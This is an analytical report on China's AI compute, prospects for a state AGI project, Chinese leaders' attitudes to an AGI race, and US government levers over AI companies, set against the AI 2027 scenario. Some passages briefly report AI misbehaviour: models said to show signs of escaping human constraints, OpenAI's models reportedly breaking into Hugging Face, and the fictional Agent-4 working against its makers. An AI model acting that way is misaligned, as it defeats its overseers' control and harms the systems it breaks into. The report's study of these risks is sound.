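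Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100e and uses 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Its computing capacity is 7 percent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Dean's forecast for the end of 2027 is therefore hard to reach. China would need 13 million H100e, or 13% of a world total of 100 million. Chinese companies owned about 1 million at the end of 2025. Huawei's 2026 production and 3 million H200s would bring them to about 5 million. In 2027 Huawei will probably add less than another million unless it finds more foreign memory. China would have to import, smuggle or rent most of the remaining roughly 7 million within a year.

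### China's prospects after 2027

China's position should improve later, though slowly. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese memory alone, Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output that year. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied, it would reach 11 percent. Under optimistic assumptions about memory production, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia should make in 2028.

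The AI Futures Project thought that China could make significant amounts of advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stayed mediocre, or in the late 2030s if the United States also cut off equipment and components. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share of the world's AI compute, measured by electricity use, will rise to 15 percent by 2031. It also expects the world's AI compute to be growing by a factor of only 1.25 a year by then, so China would no longer have to more than double its stock every year to keep its share.

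The AI Futures Project did not expect electricity to hold back American developers before 2029, because chips are the scarcer resource. If chips become plentiful in the 2030s, China's ability to build power plants quickly would make its less efficient hardware much less of a handicap. The American advantage in compute is therefore greatest if AGI arrives in the 2020s, as *AI 2027* assumes, and shrinks the longer it takes.

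## A single state-run AI project in China

In *AI 2027*, China can come close to OpenBrain's compute only by putting a large part of its own compute into one project. That project begins in mid-2026 in the scenario, a date that has now passed.

In the story, AI companies pool their findings and chips under DeepCent, and their best researchers join it over the next year. The new site, at the Tianwan nuclear plant on the coast of Jiangsu province, already has enough power for the world's largest single cluster. The researchers eventually move to guarded housing there. The story doesn't specify whether the state buys the companies or only takes charge of their research.

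China could do some of these things without the others.

| Part of centralization | Forecast in *AI 2027* | Publicly known by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared findings | Immediate sharing among AI companies in mid-2026 | Much open publication, but no state mechanism |
| Pooled chips | Almost half of China's compute in one collective in mid-2026 | A national computing network for general use |
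| State ownership or funding | Nationalization of AI research begins in mid-2026 | State-backed investors own parts of private companies |
| Restrictions on staff | Secure offices and housing, with no date for the move | Top staff and some of their families need approval to travel abroad |
| Relocation | More than 80 percent of new chips go to Tianwan from mid-2026 | Nothing |

### Shared findings and pooled chips

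Chinese AI companies already learn a lot from each other because most of them publish their models' weights and many of their methods. Moonshot, for example, gave Kimi K2 a design very similar to DeepSeek V3's. But American companies can read the same papers. In *AI 2027*, Chinese companies share unpublished findings and datasets, which would help China without helping American companies.

The government is trying to connect the country's computing power, though not for a single AI project. In June, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on AI data centers over five years, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026). The plan would link scattered data centers into one network by 2028, and the state telecom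 companies China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of it. In July, officials and engineers described the network as a decades-long effort to make computing as easy to use as electricity, according to *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (China Daily, 2026).

Such a network could make centralization easier later, because an operator that can send work to any data center can also reserve capacity for one customer. It would be less useful for training a very large model, which needs thousands of chips with extremely fast connections between them. The planned spending of about $59 billion a year is also modest for a national AGI project. It is a tenth of what Dean expected the world to spend on AI data centers in 2026.

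The draft plan would require at least 80 percent of the core technology, including AI chips, to come from Chinese suppliers. This would give the state more influence over who gets chips, but it could slow the best developers. DeepSeek has tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's chips.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy through 2030, is the first since today's kind of AI became popular and the US restricted chip exports, as DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) points out. Unlike the scenario, the plan emphasizes using AI widely, with an "AI+" program that aims to bring it into industry, science and government. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) concludes that China is promoting adoption across the economy rather than concentrating its support on the most advanced models. A project that took half the country's compute would leave much less for AI+.

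### State money in private companies

DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026, when it raised about $7.4 billion at a valuation of more than $50 billion (Li 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*). The founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control by putting in a large part of the money himself. The main outside investors were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Dina 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*).

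The state's role in DeepSeek grew in October, when some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a second funding round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that the registered investors include China Mobile and China Telecom, alongside Tencent, CATL and several private funds. Since the two telecom companies would also run most of the national computing network, DeepSeek might get favorable access to it. Such access would be a step toward the scenario, but the companies' investment alone doesn't show that DeepSeek has it.

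DeepSeek's two funding rounds raised about $23 billion. Dean's forecast implies that AI data centers cost about $24,000 per H100-equivalent in 2026, and the AI Futures Project estimated that Chinese companies pay 60 percent more for compute. At that price, $23 billion would buy about 600,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. DeepSeek will not spend all its money on compute and could not easily find that many chips, but the calculation shows that a single company could build up a large share of China's compute without nationalization.

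DeepSeek's plans also look more like those of a private company than of a state project. In July, Forkast reported that DeepSeek hoped to apply for a Shanghai stock market listing in late 2026 and start trading in the second quarter of 2027. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is absorbing the last of its rivals' best researchers at about that time. The state can control a listed company, but the company has to disclose its finances to investors, which would be awkward for a secret project.

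The Chinese state can influence a company without owning it. Since 2021 a state-backed fund has held 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board. Regulators can also investigate companies or block their products. In September they were reportedly examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). In this case the state is exercising control over two competing companies without merging them.

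### Limits on staff and foreign takeovers

Restrictions on staff are the best-supported part of the forecast. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to go abroad. The Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026) reported in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* that by late September the requirement also covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short holidays. China had long applied similar limits to nuclear scientists, important university researchers and managers of state companies.

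New national rules that took effect on 15 September allow the authorities to stop people from leaving China if they are considered a danger to "industrial or technological security". The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes the political scientist Chong Ja Ian, who warned that such terms are vague and that outsiders will learn how China applies them only from cases.

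The government also forced the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a successful maker of AI agents founded by a Chinese team. Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore. Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI · 2026-05-02* (2026), an automated news digest, reports that the NDRC still claimed authority because the core technology came from China and the company had not fully separated from its Chinese affiliates.

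These measures make it harder for people and technology to leave China, but they don't make AI companies work together. An engineer who needs permission to visit California can still move from DeepSeek to ByteDance. The government could want such limits only to prevent a brain drain, so they are weak evidence that it is preparing a national project. They also don't protect data centers from hackers. Dean expected DeepCent to reach security level 3 by December 2026 mainly because of its new state project, and travel limits provide only a small part of the protection at that level.

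### AGI research in Wuhan

China already has state-backed AGI research, but some of it is organized very differently from a guarded site full of language-model researchers. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes an attempt to develop AGI by spreading AI across a city.

The effort began in 2021 with a plan by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan to use AI in local industry and science and improve it through what it learned there. The Wuhan AI Computing Center hosts their large model, Zidong Taichu. By September 2024 the center was reportedly serving 300 companies.

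A second group arrived in 2022 under Peking University. Its chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, also directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and believes that real AGI must learn by acting in an environment. The group is building a "social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people based on data about individuals and public services. City officials could use it to predict a policy's effects or monitor people's movements. The researchers hope that the AI will become more general as it learns from this society, guided by values acceptable to the Communist Party. China's main research funding agency included such work in its 2025 guide for AGI projects.

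The computing power involved is small. The AI Computing Center had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024, and Hannas and colleagues cite a projection of 30 exaflops for the whole city in 2025. An H100 can do about one petaflop with 16-bit numbers. If Wuhan's figures use the same precision, the center has the equivalent of about 400 H100s and the city about 30,000. The city's total would be about 3 percent of the computing power Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

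Hannas and colleagues think the Wuhan project could matter far more than DeepSeek's early success, because its developers want to extend it to the rest of China. So far the leading models show little sign of this. The Chinese models that came closest to the American ones in 2026 were from companies in Beijing and Hangzhou. Wuhan shows that the state can pursue AGI seriously without following the scenario's plan. The state supports at least two groups there with different theories, and wants them to serve local businesses and government while they do their research.

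### Whether the companies might still merge

China's political system makes a merger easier to imagine there than in the United States. Johnson (2025) argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that AGI is a top priority in the party's increasingly centralized technology planning. Success would help China catch up with American companies and let the party build its own rules into the technology. If the party expects AGI to be very powerful, it may not want a private founder to control it.

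China has also carried out large secret projects before. It tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb less than three years later, despite being poor and losing Soviet help. But the state already employed the scientists it needed and had no private bomb makers to take over. It also knew the weapon would work, whereas nobody knows yet which method or company will reach AGI first. A government that had put DeepSeek in charge in early 2025 might have missed out on Kimi K3, which Moonshot built with its own team.

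The shortage of chips is a better argument for pooling. When chips are split among several companies, the companies repeat similar experiments, and none can train a model as large as they could together. In the compute comparison above, the leading American company has at least seven times the compute of a typical large Chinese company, but about twice that of a project that pools two-thirds of China's supply.

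However, nationalization could also reduce China's access to chips. Moonshot depends on foreign compute, and other Chinese companies rent chips in Southeast Asia or buy smuggled ones. The US government could more easily justify cutting off a single state project than many private customers, and foreign data center operators would have more reason to refuse it. China could reduce this risk by keeping the companies formally separate while coordinating their work. A public takeover would therefore be a poor indicator of centralization, because it might come late or never.

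Local governments would probably resist as well. Each wants its own data centers and AI companies, and few would willingly send their chips and best researchers to Jiangsu. State media present this variety as a strength. People's Daily's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026) describes an industry that is "locally tailored but nationally coordinated" across 31 provincial-level regions. In *China's Approach to AI*, Yu (2026) calls the national approach "managed pluralism", in which the state builds infrastructure and steers many competing companies.

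This local competition wastes money. JPMorganChase cites estimates that as many as 80 percent of China's data centers may be idle. Beijing could take that as a reason to centralize, but its own record with chips is mixed. In 2021 the Wuhan chipmaker HSMC, which had promised a project worth more than 100 billion yuan, collapsed without producing a commercial chip. In 2022 investigators detained several leaders of the national chip investment fund on suspicion of corruption. State money also helped build successful chipmakers, so a national AI project wouldn't necessarily fail, but these failures give Beijing a reason to let private investors and competing companies test ideas first.

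The state project could also begin later than the scenario forecast. The AI Futures Project found that AI progressed in 2025 at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the 15 months between the scenario's publication and mid-2026 would become 23, and the state project would begin around March 2027. This estimate is rough because a political decision need not follow the pace of AI progress.

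### What a secret project would leave visible

A project as large as the one in *AI 2027* would be hard to hide. Huawei should make chips equivalent to about 880,000 H100s in 2026. At the efficiency of Huawei's data center in Horinger, 80 percent of them (about 700,000 H100 equivalents) would need about 1.5 gigawatts, more than a typical large nuclear reactor produces. Satellites could detect the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. Other Chinese companies would also notice that most new chips had disappeared from the market.

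China could hide a collective more easily by leaving the chips where they are and giving its researchers remote access. Outsiders would then have to look for changes in what companies and people do. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because they had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. Similar signs in China would be well-known researchers who no longer publish or change jobs, several companies that stop releasing models at once, or large purchases of chips with no matching increase in services for customers.

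Most of the public evidence from late 2026 is against a single state-run project. Moonshot and DeepSeek released new models in July and September, and DeepSeek was raising money from private investors in October. Export controls and better defenses against distillation are enough to explain the delays at Z.AI and Moonshot that autumn, though the delays could also fit a secret diversion of chips.

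A smaller project could still exist. At Horinger's efficiency, 50,000 H100e would need only about 105 megawatts, and a facility of that size could pass for an ordinary commercial data center. A few hundred researchers could work there without leaving an obvious gap in the industry. But such a project would have only about 5 percent of the compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, far less than the half that *AI 2027* predicted.

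## Whether China's leaders want to win a race to AGI

In *AI 2027*, hawks in Beijing convince a reluctant General Secretary in mid-2026 that China can no longer ignore the race to AGI. The lack of a visible state project doesn't rule this out, because China's leaders could want to win the race before they set up a project to do it.

The claim that China is racing to AGI often combines four separate claims about its leaders: that they think AGI is possible soon, that they think being first decides world power, that they are directing resources to it, and that they fear losing control of it. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A leader who expects AGI soon but thinks rivals would copy it within months has little reason to race. A leader who fears losing control of AI might still race to keep a rival from building AGI first.

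| Claim about China's leaders | Strong evidence would be | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| They think AGI is possible soon | Plans that depend on a date for AGI | Praise for AI as a strategic technology |
| They think being first decides world power | Sacrifices of other goals for speed | General talk of competition |
| They are directing resources to AGI | Chips and money reserved for AGI research | Spending on AI in general |
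| They fear losing control of AI | Limits on China's own strongest models | Warnings aimed at other countries |

The terms are also ambiguous. Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, advises people to ask first what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. AGI has become such a buzzword that Shanghai has an "AGI Bar". The usual Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean just "general-purpose AI", so how often officials use it is weak evidence that they want to win a race to AGI.

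### Official plans and speeches

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 with what ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* called his biggest speech on AI yet. He asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and called for AI to be "a trusted tool for humanity". His four proposals covered open development, security, exchange between civilizations and global governance, and none mentioned AGI. In describing China's own record, he praised the AI+ program, smart devices and intelligent manufacturing.

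Thirteen days later the Politburo, made up of the party's most senior leaders, again called for more work on AI+ and a new "intelligent economy" (智能经济), Jiemian News (2026) reported. Xi also did not mention AGI at a 2025 Politburo study session, where he described AI as a strategic technology that would lead a new industrial transformation.

*An anon asks the question*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2025, presented the dispute as a dialogue between a believer and a skeptic. The skeptic made the stronger case, arguing that Xi had praised the mobilization behind China's nuclear weapons and first satellite but had not started anything similar for AGI. The skeptic also argued that DeepSeek's success had mainly led companies to add its model to existing products, from WeChat to air conditioners.

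Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that China is competing to spread AI through its economy and that AI has no finish line. He points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years and that software is easier to copy than nuclear weapons. He compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a hare alone. In this comparison, America is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself while China collects hares. The comparison is weak in one respect, since one country might well build superintelligence without the other's help.

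Graylin's evidence about chips is stronger. After the US allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, the Chinese government made its companies get approval before buying any. In July the American official in charge of export controls told Congress that only a "trivial" number had reached China under US licenses, according to Transformer. A government determined to reach AGI by 2027 would have wanted as many of these chips as it could get. The restraint makes more sense if China's leaders expect a long contest and want to build up their own chipmakers first. This is better evidence that they don't believe AGI is close than that they aren't interested in it.

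China's leaders can be enthusiastic about AI without wanting to race to AGI. The introduction to Di Dongsheng's *China's AI Strategy* says Xi has a "messianic" belief that AI can fix all the country's problems, but it describes the leadership's approach as pragmatic and focused on specific uses. Di himself expects the American AI "bubble" to burst.

### Signs that China does seek AGI

Many of China's leading AI companies are openly trying to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long said this is the company's goal. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive gave a keynote titled "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence", according to NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*. Helen Toner of CSET contributed to the article, which CSET said challenges the view that China cares only about practical uses of AI. Z.AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training",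 and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

These statements are better evidence about the companies than about the government. Alibaba's keynote also helped drive its share price to historic levels, which gives other executives a reason to make similar statements. Graylin writes that the Chinese government knew little about DeepSeek's advances before January 2025.

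China's government has some plans for AGI. The new Five-Year Plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models, according to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, and Johnson argued in 2025 that AGI had become central to the party's technology strategy. Many Chinese scientists expect human-level AI to require interaction with the physical world, and their view is gaining influence among policymakers in Beijing. The Wuhan project follows this approach, which Hannas and colleagues call "embodiment" (具身).

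If AGI has to learn from factories, robots and cities, spreading AI through industry could also help China develop AGI. The emphasis on AI+ would then be weaker evidence that China's leaders are indifferent to AGI than the skeptics suppose. But this approach would probably take years, and it offers no obvious way to win a race that *AI 2027* predicts will end in 2027 or 2028.

Chinese writing on security provides some further support. Zhou Li (2026) wrote in September that all major countries see AI as key to seizing the "commanding heights" (制高点) of future development, in areas from industry to defense. Cowhig's (2026) list of Chinese texts in *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?* includes one by the state security authorities on AI and national security. Security concerns about AI can be about spying, cyberattacks or ordinary weapons as easily as AGI.

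China's leaders would also have good reasons to hide a race. Announcing one, like openly nationalizing the AI companies, could lose China its access to foreign chips. A speech to foreign guests in Shanghai is therefore poor evidence of what Xi wants, and decisions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Beijing has limited chip purchases. It also let Moonshot plan to publish the weights of Kimi K3, which would be an odd choice for a government that thought being first decides world power. But Kimi K3 was still behind the best American models, so publishing it gave away little.

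### The *Qiushi* essay and fears of losing control

The most striking official warning appeared in *Qiushi* (求是, "Seeking Truth"), the party's theory journal, on 16 November 2026. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) discusses faked recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and military AI that could escalate a conflict by mistake. The essay then calls it even more alarming that frontier models show "signs of escaping human constraints" (脱离人类约束的迹象). It warns that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival.

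According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. It may still be the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence that doesn't imply rapid self-improvement by AI. The self-improvement reading seems more likely, because Qing Yuan also writes that advanced AI agents already show "continuous self-evolution" (持续自我进化).

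Qing Yuan's long essay mentions the threat to human survival in one sentence and is mostly about unequal access to AI, conflicting national rules and American export controls. Qing Yuan wants AI to remain under human control but also wants industry to have room to experiment, and does not propose slowing AI development.

In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Zhong Yan (2026) had already written on *Qiushi*'s website that more and more people saw loss of control as a "real" (真实存在) risk. Zhong blamed the American preference for markets over safety and insisted that the answer was better governance, not refusing to develop AI. The website repeated the November essay's warning about human survival eleven days after the essay appeared, so the editors had not backed away from it.

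Chinese experts disagree about these dangers. In an interview, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi argues that people would not understand much of a superintelligence's thinking and that safety should come first. Zeng works at the Institute of Automation, which helped start the Wuhan project, so this warning about what might follow AGI comes from within an institution that is pursuing it. Tsinghua CISS, a university center for security studies, treats "existential risk" partly as an American way of framing the issue. It argues that this framing makes American technology companies look like both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it.

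Rules for Chinese companies would be better evidence than essays that China's leaders fear losing control of AI. China's economic planning agency promised on 3 November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Reuters reported in July that China was considering restrictions on its most capable models, possibly including limits on publishing their weights. Transformer, which cited that report, expected Chinese models to develop dangerous abilities within about six months and companies to stop publishing their best weights fairly soon. If companies publish the weights of models with dangerous abilities anyway, the leaders' fear of losing control is probably not very strong.

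### How Chinese media covered *AI 2027*

Chinese readers could learn about *AI 2027* within a day of its release. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines nine articles, videos and discussions, mostly from 4 to 7 April 2025. The most prominent was an article by the technology outlet 新智元 ("New Intelligence Era") that appeared on two large news sites, Sina Finance and The Paper. The article's timeline ran from the world's most expensive AI in late 2025 to Agent-5 in December 2027 but left out everything about China.

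Someone on the video site Bilibili posted the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of the scenario's authors, but the excerpt ended before the part about the race with China. A post on the programmers' site Juejin covered Taiwan and the theft of model weights, but it presented the whole scenario as science fiction and had 24 views after two weeks.

People discussed the race more freely on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, where one thread had about 155,000 views. Some took the forecast seriously because of Kokotajlo's record. Others called it "semi-science fiction" and suspected it was meant to influence American policy. Many objected to China's role as the antagonist.

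*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage* suggests that censorship could reveal how seriously Beijing takes AGI. If AGI became a security priority, the authorities might block foreign forecasts more consistently, enforce a single position in domestic debate and publish official messages about China's ambitions. In April 2025 the *AI 2027* website was still accessible in China without special software, and the cuts in Chinese coverage of it looked like self-censorship.

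This signal is hard to interpret because *AI 2027* also describes a Chinese AI betraying the party, which a cautious editor would remove whatever the government thought of AGI. By August 2026, Sina Finance had published a column by 余华莘 (2026) that presented *Situational Awareness* to general readers, including its account of an intelligence explosion and a technology contest between nations. This suggests the subject had become easier to discuss, but two articles by different writers don't show a change of policy.

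### The reluctant leader in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, the General Secretary prefers manufacturing to software until mid-2026, when he commits to winning a race to AGI. His earlier preference matches the public record well, but the change of mind does not. Xi's Shanghai speech and the July Politburo meeting took place at about the time the scenario predicted the change, and both continued to emphasize the use of AI in industry. Xi might have changed his mind in private, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone in the Politburo is arguing for a race. But China kept restricting purchases of better chips, which a leader who had just committed to winning a race would have had little reason to do.

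In the scenario, the same leader later seeks a treaty and offers large concessions because China is losing a race that it considers decisive. Xi's call for human control and the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced after their November meeting are compatible with an interest in a treaty. But the real government has other reasons to want international rules, such as weakening the case for export controls and winning support from developing countries. Qing Yuan proposes that cooperation begin with disaster relief, public health and climate warnings, which is much more modest than a pause in AI research.

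### Whether American race talk could create the belief

Americans have been much more explicit than Chinese officials about AGI deciding world power. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) warned that American economic and military dominance would "evaporate" if China gained a decisive advantage in AI.

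Such statements could push Beijing to race by persuading Chinese leaders that AGI is close, since the Americans have the best models and might know something China doesn't. They could also make racing look prudent to leaders who doubt that AGI is close. A leader who gives the American view only a 10 percent chance of being right might still spend heavily to avoid being dominated. Some people in China have told foreign visitors that a prominent American state project would be the fastest way to make Beijing take AGI seriously.

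Chinese scholars do pay attention to how the United States views AI competition with China. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University points out that the last three US administrations treated China as America's main rival in AI, according to the university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. The center has also discussed Anthropic's paper on the 2028 scenarios alongside remarks by the US secretary of state about keeping America's lead. On Zhihu, a few readers responded to *AI 2027* by urging their government to be tougher on the United States or take Taiwan.

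So far, though, talk of a race seems to have done more to convince Chinese writers that America wants to hold China back than that AGI is near. When Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the scholar Jiang Yuhao replied that a new name would not make AI more useful to the economy, and that productivity gains had hardly spread beyond the technology sector (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By contrast, Zhong Yan's warning about losing control followed a break-in by AI models. Clear proof that AI was speeding up American research, or a US government project to build AGI, would therefore probably do more to change minds in Beijing than further speeches about a race.

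## US government control over AI companies

In both main scenarios, the US government takes more control of AI companies as AI improves. In *AI 2027*, officials help manage the leading company by October 2027, and Aschenbrenner expects a government-led project in 2027 or 2028. In reality, by early December 2026 the government had used contracts, a blacklist and private requests to influence AI companies, but it was not running any of them.

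### Degrees of control

State control can mean anything from hearing about a new model to owning the company that built it.

| Degree | What the government can do | Step in the AI 2027 story | Reason in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefings | Learn about models the public has not seen | OpenBrain shows officials Agent-2 in February 2027 | OpenBrain wants good relations with the only body that could stop it |
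| Contracts | Buy services and set terms | Defense contracts grow from late 2026 | Hacking, data analysis and research |
| Security requirements | Decide how the company protects its models and who works on them | Stricter contract terms in February, clearances in May, wiretaps on staff in August | Chinese spying |
| Access before release | Test a model and perhaps delay it | Officials see unreleased models, but have no stated right to block them | Military uses, especially hacking |
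| A say in management | Vote on the company's decisions | A joint Oversight Committee in October | Fear of the AI, of the company's power and of job losses |
| Forced transfer of resources | Move chips or data centers between companies | Plans in August, used in November in the slowdown ending | A threat to the American lead |
| Ownership | Choose the managers and keep the results | The president considers it in February and declines | Fear of slowing the work |

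Nearly all the government's influence in *AI 2027* comes through one defense contract. The Pentagon signs it in 2026 and later amends it to add security rules, clearances and finally an oversight committee, so the White House doesn't need a new law. OpenBrain could refuse the amendments, but it depends on the president's support, which protects it when its American rivals push for rules to slow it down in July 2027.

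In AI 2027, the government's motives change during 2027. In February, officials mainly want to use Agent-2 for hacking and keep it from China, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. By October, they also fear that Agent-4 is working against its makers and that OpenBrain's aims differ from the country's. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest.

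Aschenbrenner expects the government to go further. In the chapter *The Project* of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that it will be "at the helm" and that the leading companies will merge "voluntarily" (the scare quotes are his). He thinks the government could direct the project in practice without buying the companies, working with them much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. On the scale above, this combines a large say in management with pooled researchers and chips.

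Aschenbrenner presents government control of AI companies as a forecast rather than something he would normally want. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* quotes his statement that he "would almost never advocate for heavy government involvement in technology or industry" and contrasts it with what it calls a plan for the largest peacetime nationalization in American history. "Nationalization" fairly describes the amount of control Aschenbrenner expects, but not the legal form that control would take.

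### The argument for taking control

The argument for government control starts from the military value of advanced AI. In *AI 2027*, defense officials worry in August 2027 that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, or that a six-month lead could leave an opponent defenseless against hacking. A company with such a model would have a weapon more powerful than anything a government normally leaves in private hands, and its chief executive would have unelected power over the country.

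The second part of the argument is that companies cannot protect such a model by themselves. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, and calls for deeper government involvement on those grounds. The security assessments described earlier support the claim that the companies are vulnerable, but don't establish that China has penetrated all of them.

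These points support security rules and a veto over dangerous uses more than they support a state-run project. The US government regulates private nuclear power plants without running them. The argument for direct control is strongest if one company is far ahead and its model is mostly a weapon, and weaker if several companies have similar models that millions of businesses use.

*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that treating AI as a national security issue helps create the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes, because governments that see a threat to the nation prefer military force and deterrence to cooperation against a danger all countries share. This is a reason not to promote his view, but it doesn't show that his forecast is wrong. If the view is persuasive enough to be dangerous, it also makes a government project more likely.

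### Reasons a government might hold back

The president's advisers in *AI 2027*, who are technology executives, warn that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". Some events in the story support this warning. Procurement rules slow the military's use of OpenBrain's models in 2026, and the security clearances of May 2027 push out some foreign researchers and people who worry about AI safety. Losing them does OpenBrain little harm because AI already does most of its research. The same clearance requirements would have hurt a real company much more in 2026.

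The government can direct research that private companies carry out. During the Manhattan Project, the chemical company DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium, while the government paid for them and decided their purpose. A similar arrangement for AI could leave the companies' staff and managers in place. The work would still slow down if officials had to approve each experiment or limited what researchers could tell each other.

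The government also has few people who understand the most advanced models. The Institute for Progress recommends giving the testing center CAISI at least $84 million a year and letting it advise senior officials directly. That budget would be about 0.2% of the $40 billion that OpenBrain spends on compute in 2026. The gap suggests that CAISI is far from being able to manage a company like OpenBrain, though $84 million may be enough for its present work, since testing models costs far less than building them.

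Companies can also use their political influence to resist government control. They advise presidents, employ many people and can go to court, and their researchers can resign. A government that needs their cooperation may prefer a contract to a takeover. In the story, though, OpenBrain uses its closeness to the president against its competitors, and each favor it receives lets the White House ask for more in return.

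### The Defense Production Act

The main legal tool in the scenarios is the Defense Production Act (DPA). The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the DPA's three remaining parts. Title I covers priority for government orders and the distribution of goods, Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII contains general provisions.

| Power | Possible use with an AI company | Legal position |
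|---|---|---|
| Priority (Title I) | The government gets an existing model or service before other customers | Well established |
| Compelled contracts (Title I) | The company must accept a government order | Disputed for products it does not already sell |
| Allocation (Title I) | The president decides who gets computing services or facilities | Broad wording, hardly used since the Korean War |
| Financial support (Title III) | The government helps pay for chips or secure data centers | Established, but needs money from Congress |
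| Information (Title VII) | The company must report on training and safety tests | Biden used it in 2023 |
| Voluntary agreements (Title VII) | Companies coordinate their work for national defense | Needs their consent |

The power to demand information from companies is the mildest form of compulsion. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used it to make developers report on their training runs, the protection of their model weights and the results of tests in which people tried to make models misbehave. The order did not let the government take a model or stop its release.

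*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Act's priority power only puts the government ahead of other customers for something the company already sells. Requiring a company to make something new is much harder to justify. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, notes that some agencies believe they have this power, but argues that Congress should have stated it clearly if it meant to grant it. A federal regulation also lets companies reject orders for items they do not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

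This makes the definition of an AI product important. If the Pentagon wants a model without the company's ban on certain uses, it can argue that it is asking for the same model on different terms. The company can reply that the restrictions are part of what it sells. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher cited by Rozenshtein, thought neither side had an easy case. Rozenshtein thought the government might have a slight advantage, because the law lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary.

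An order to retrain the model would be easier to challenge, because a retrained model looks more like a new product. The government could answer that the law's definition of services includes developing critical technology. The company might also argue that its training choices are expression, so forcing it to change them would violate its freedom of speech. The Supreme Court has protected some choices that companies make with algorithms, but it has not decided this question.

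### Moving data centers to one company

The plan in *AI 2027* to raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent would require the government to take chips from the other American companies. Together these companies have 50 percent of the world's compute, so they would lose 60 percent of what they have.

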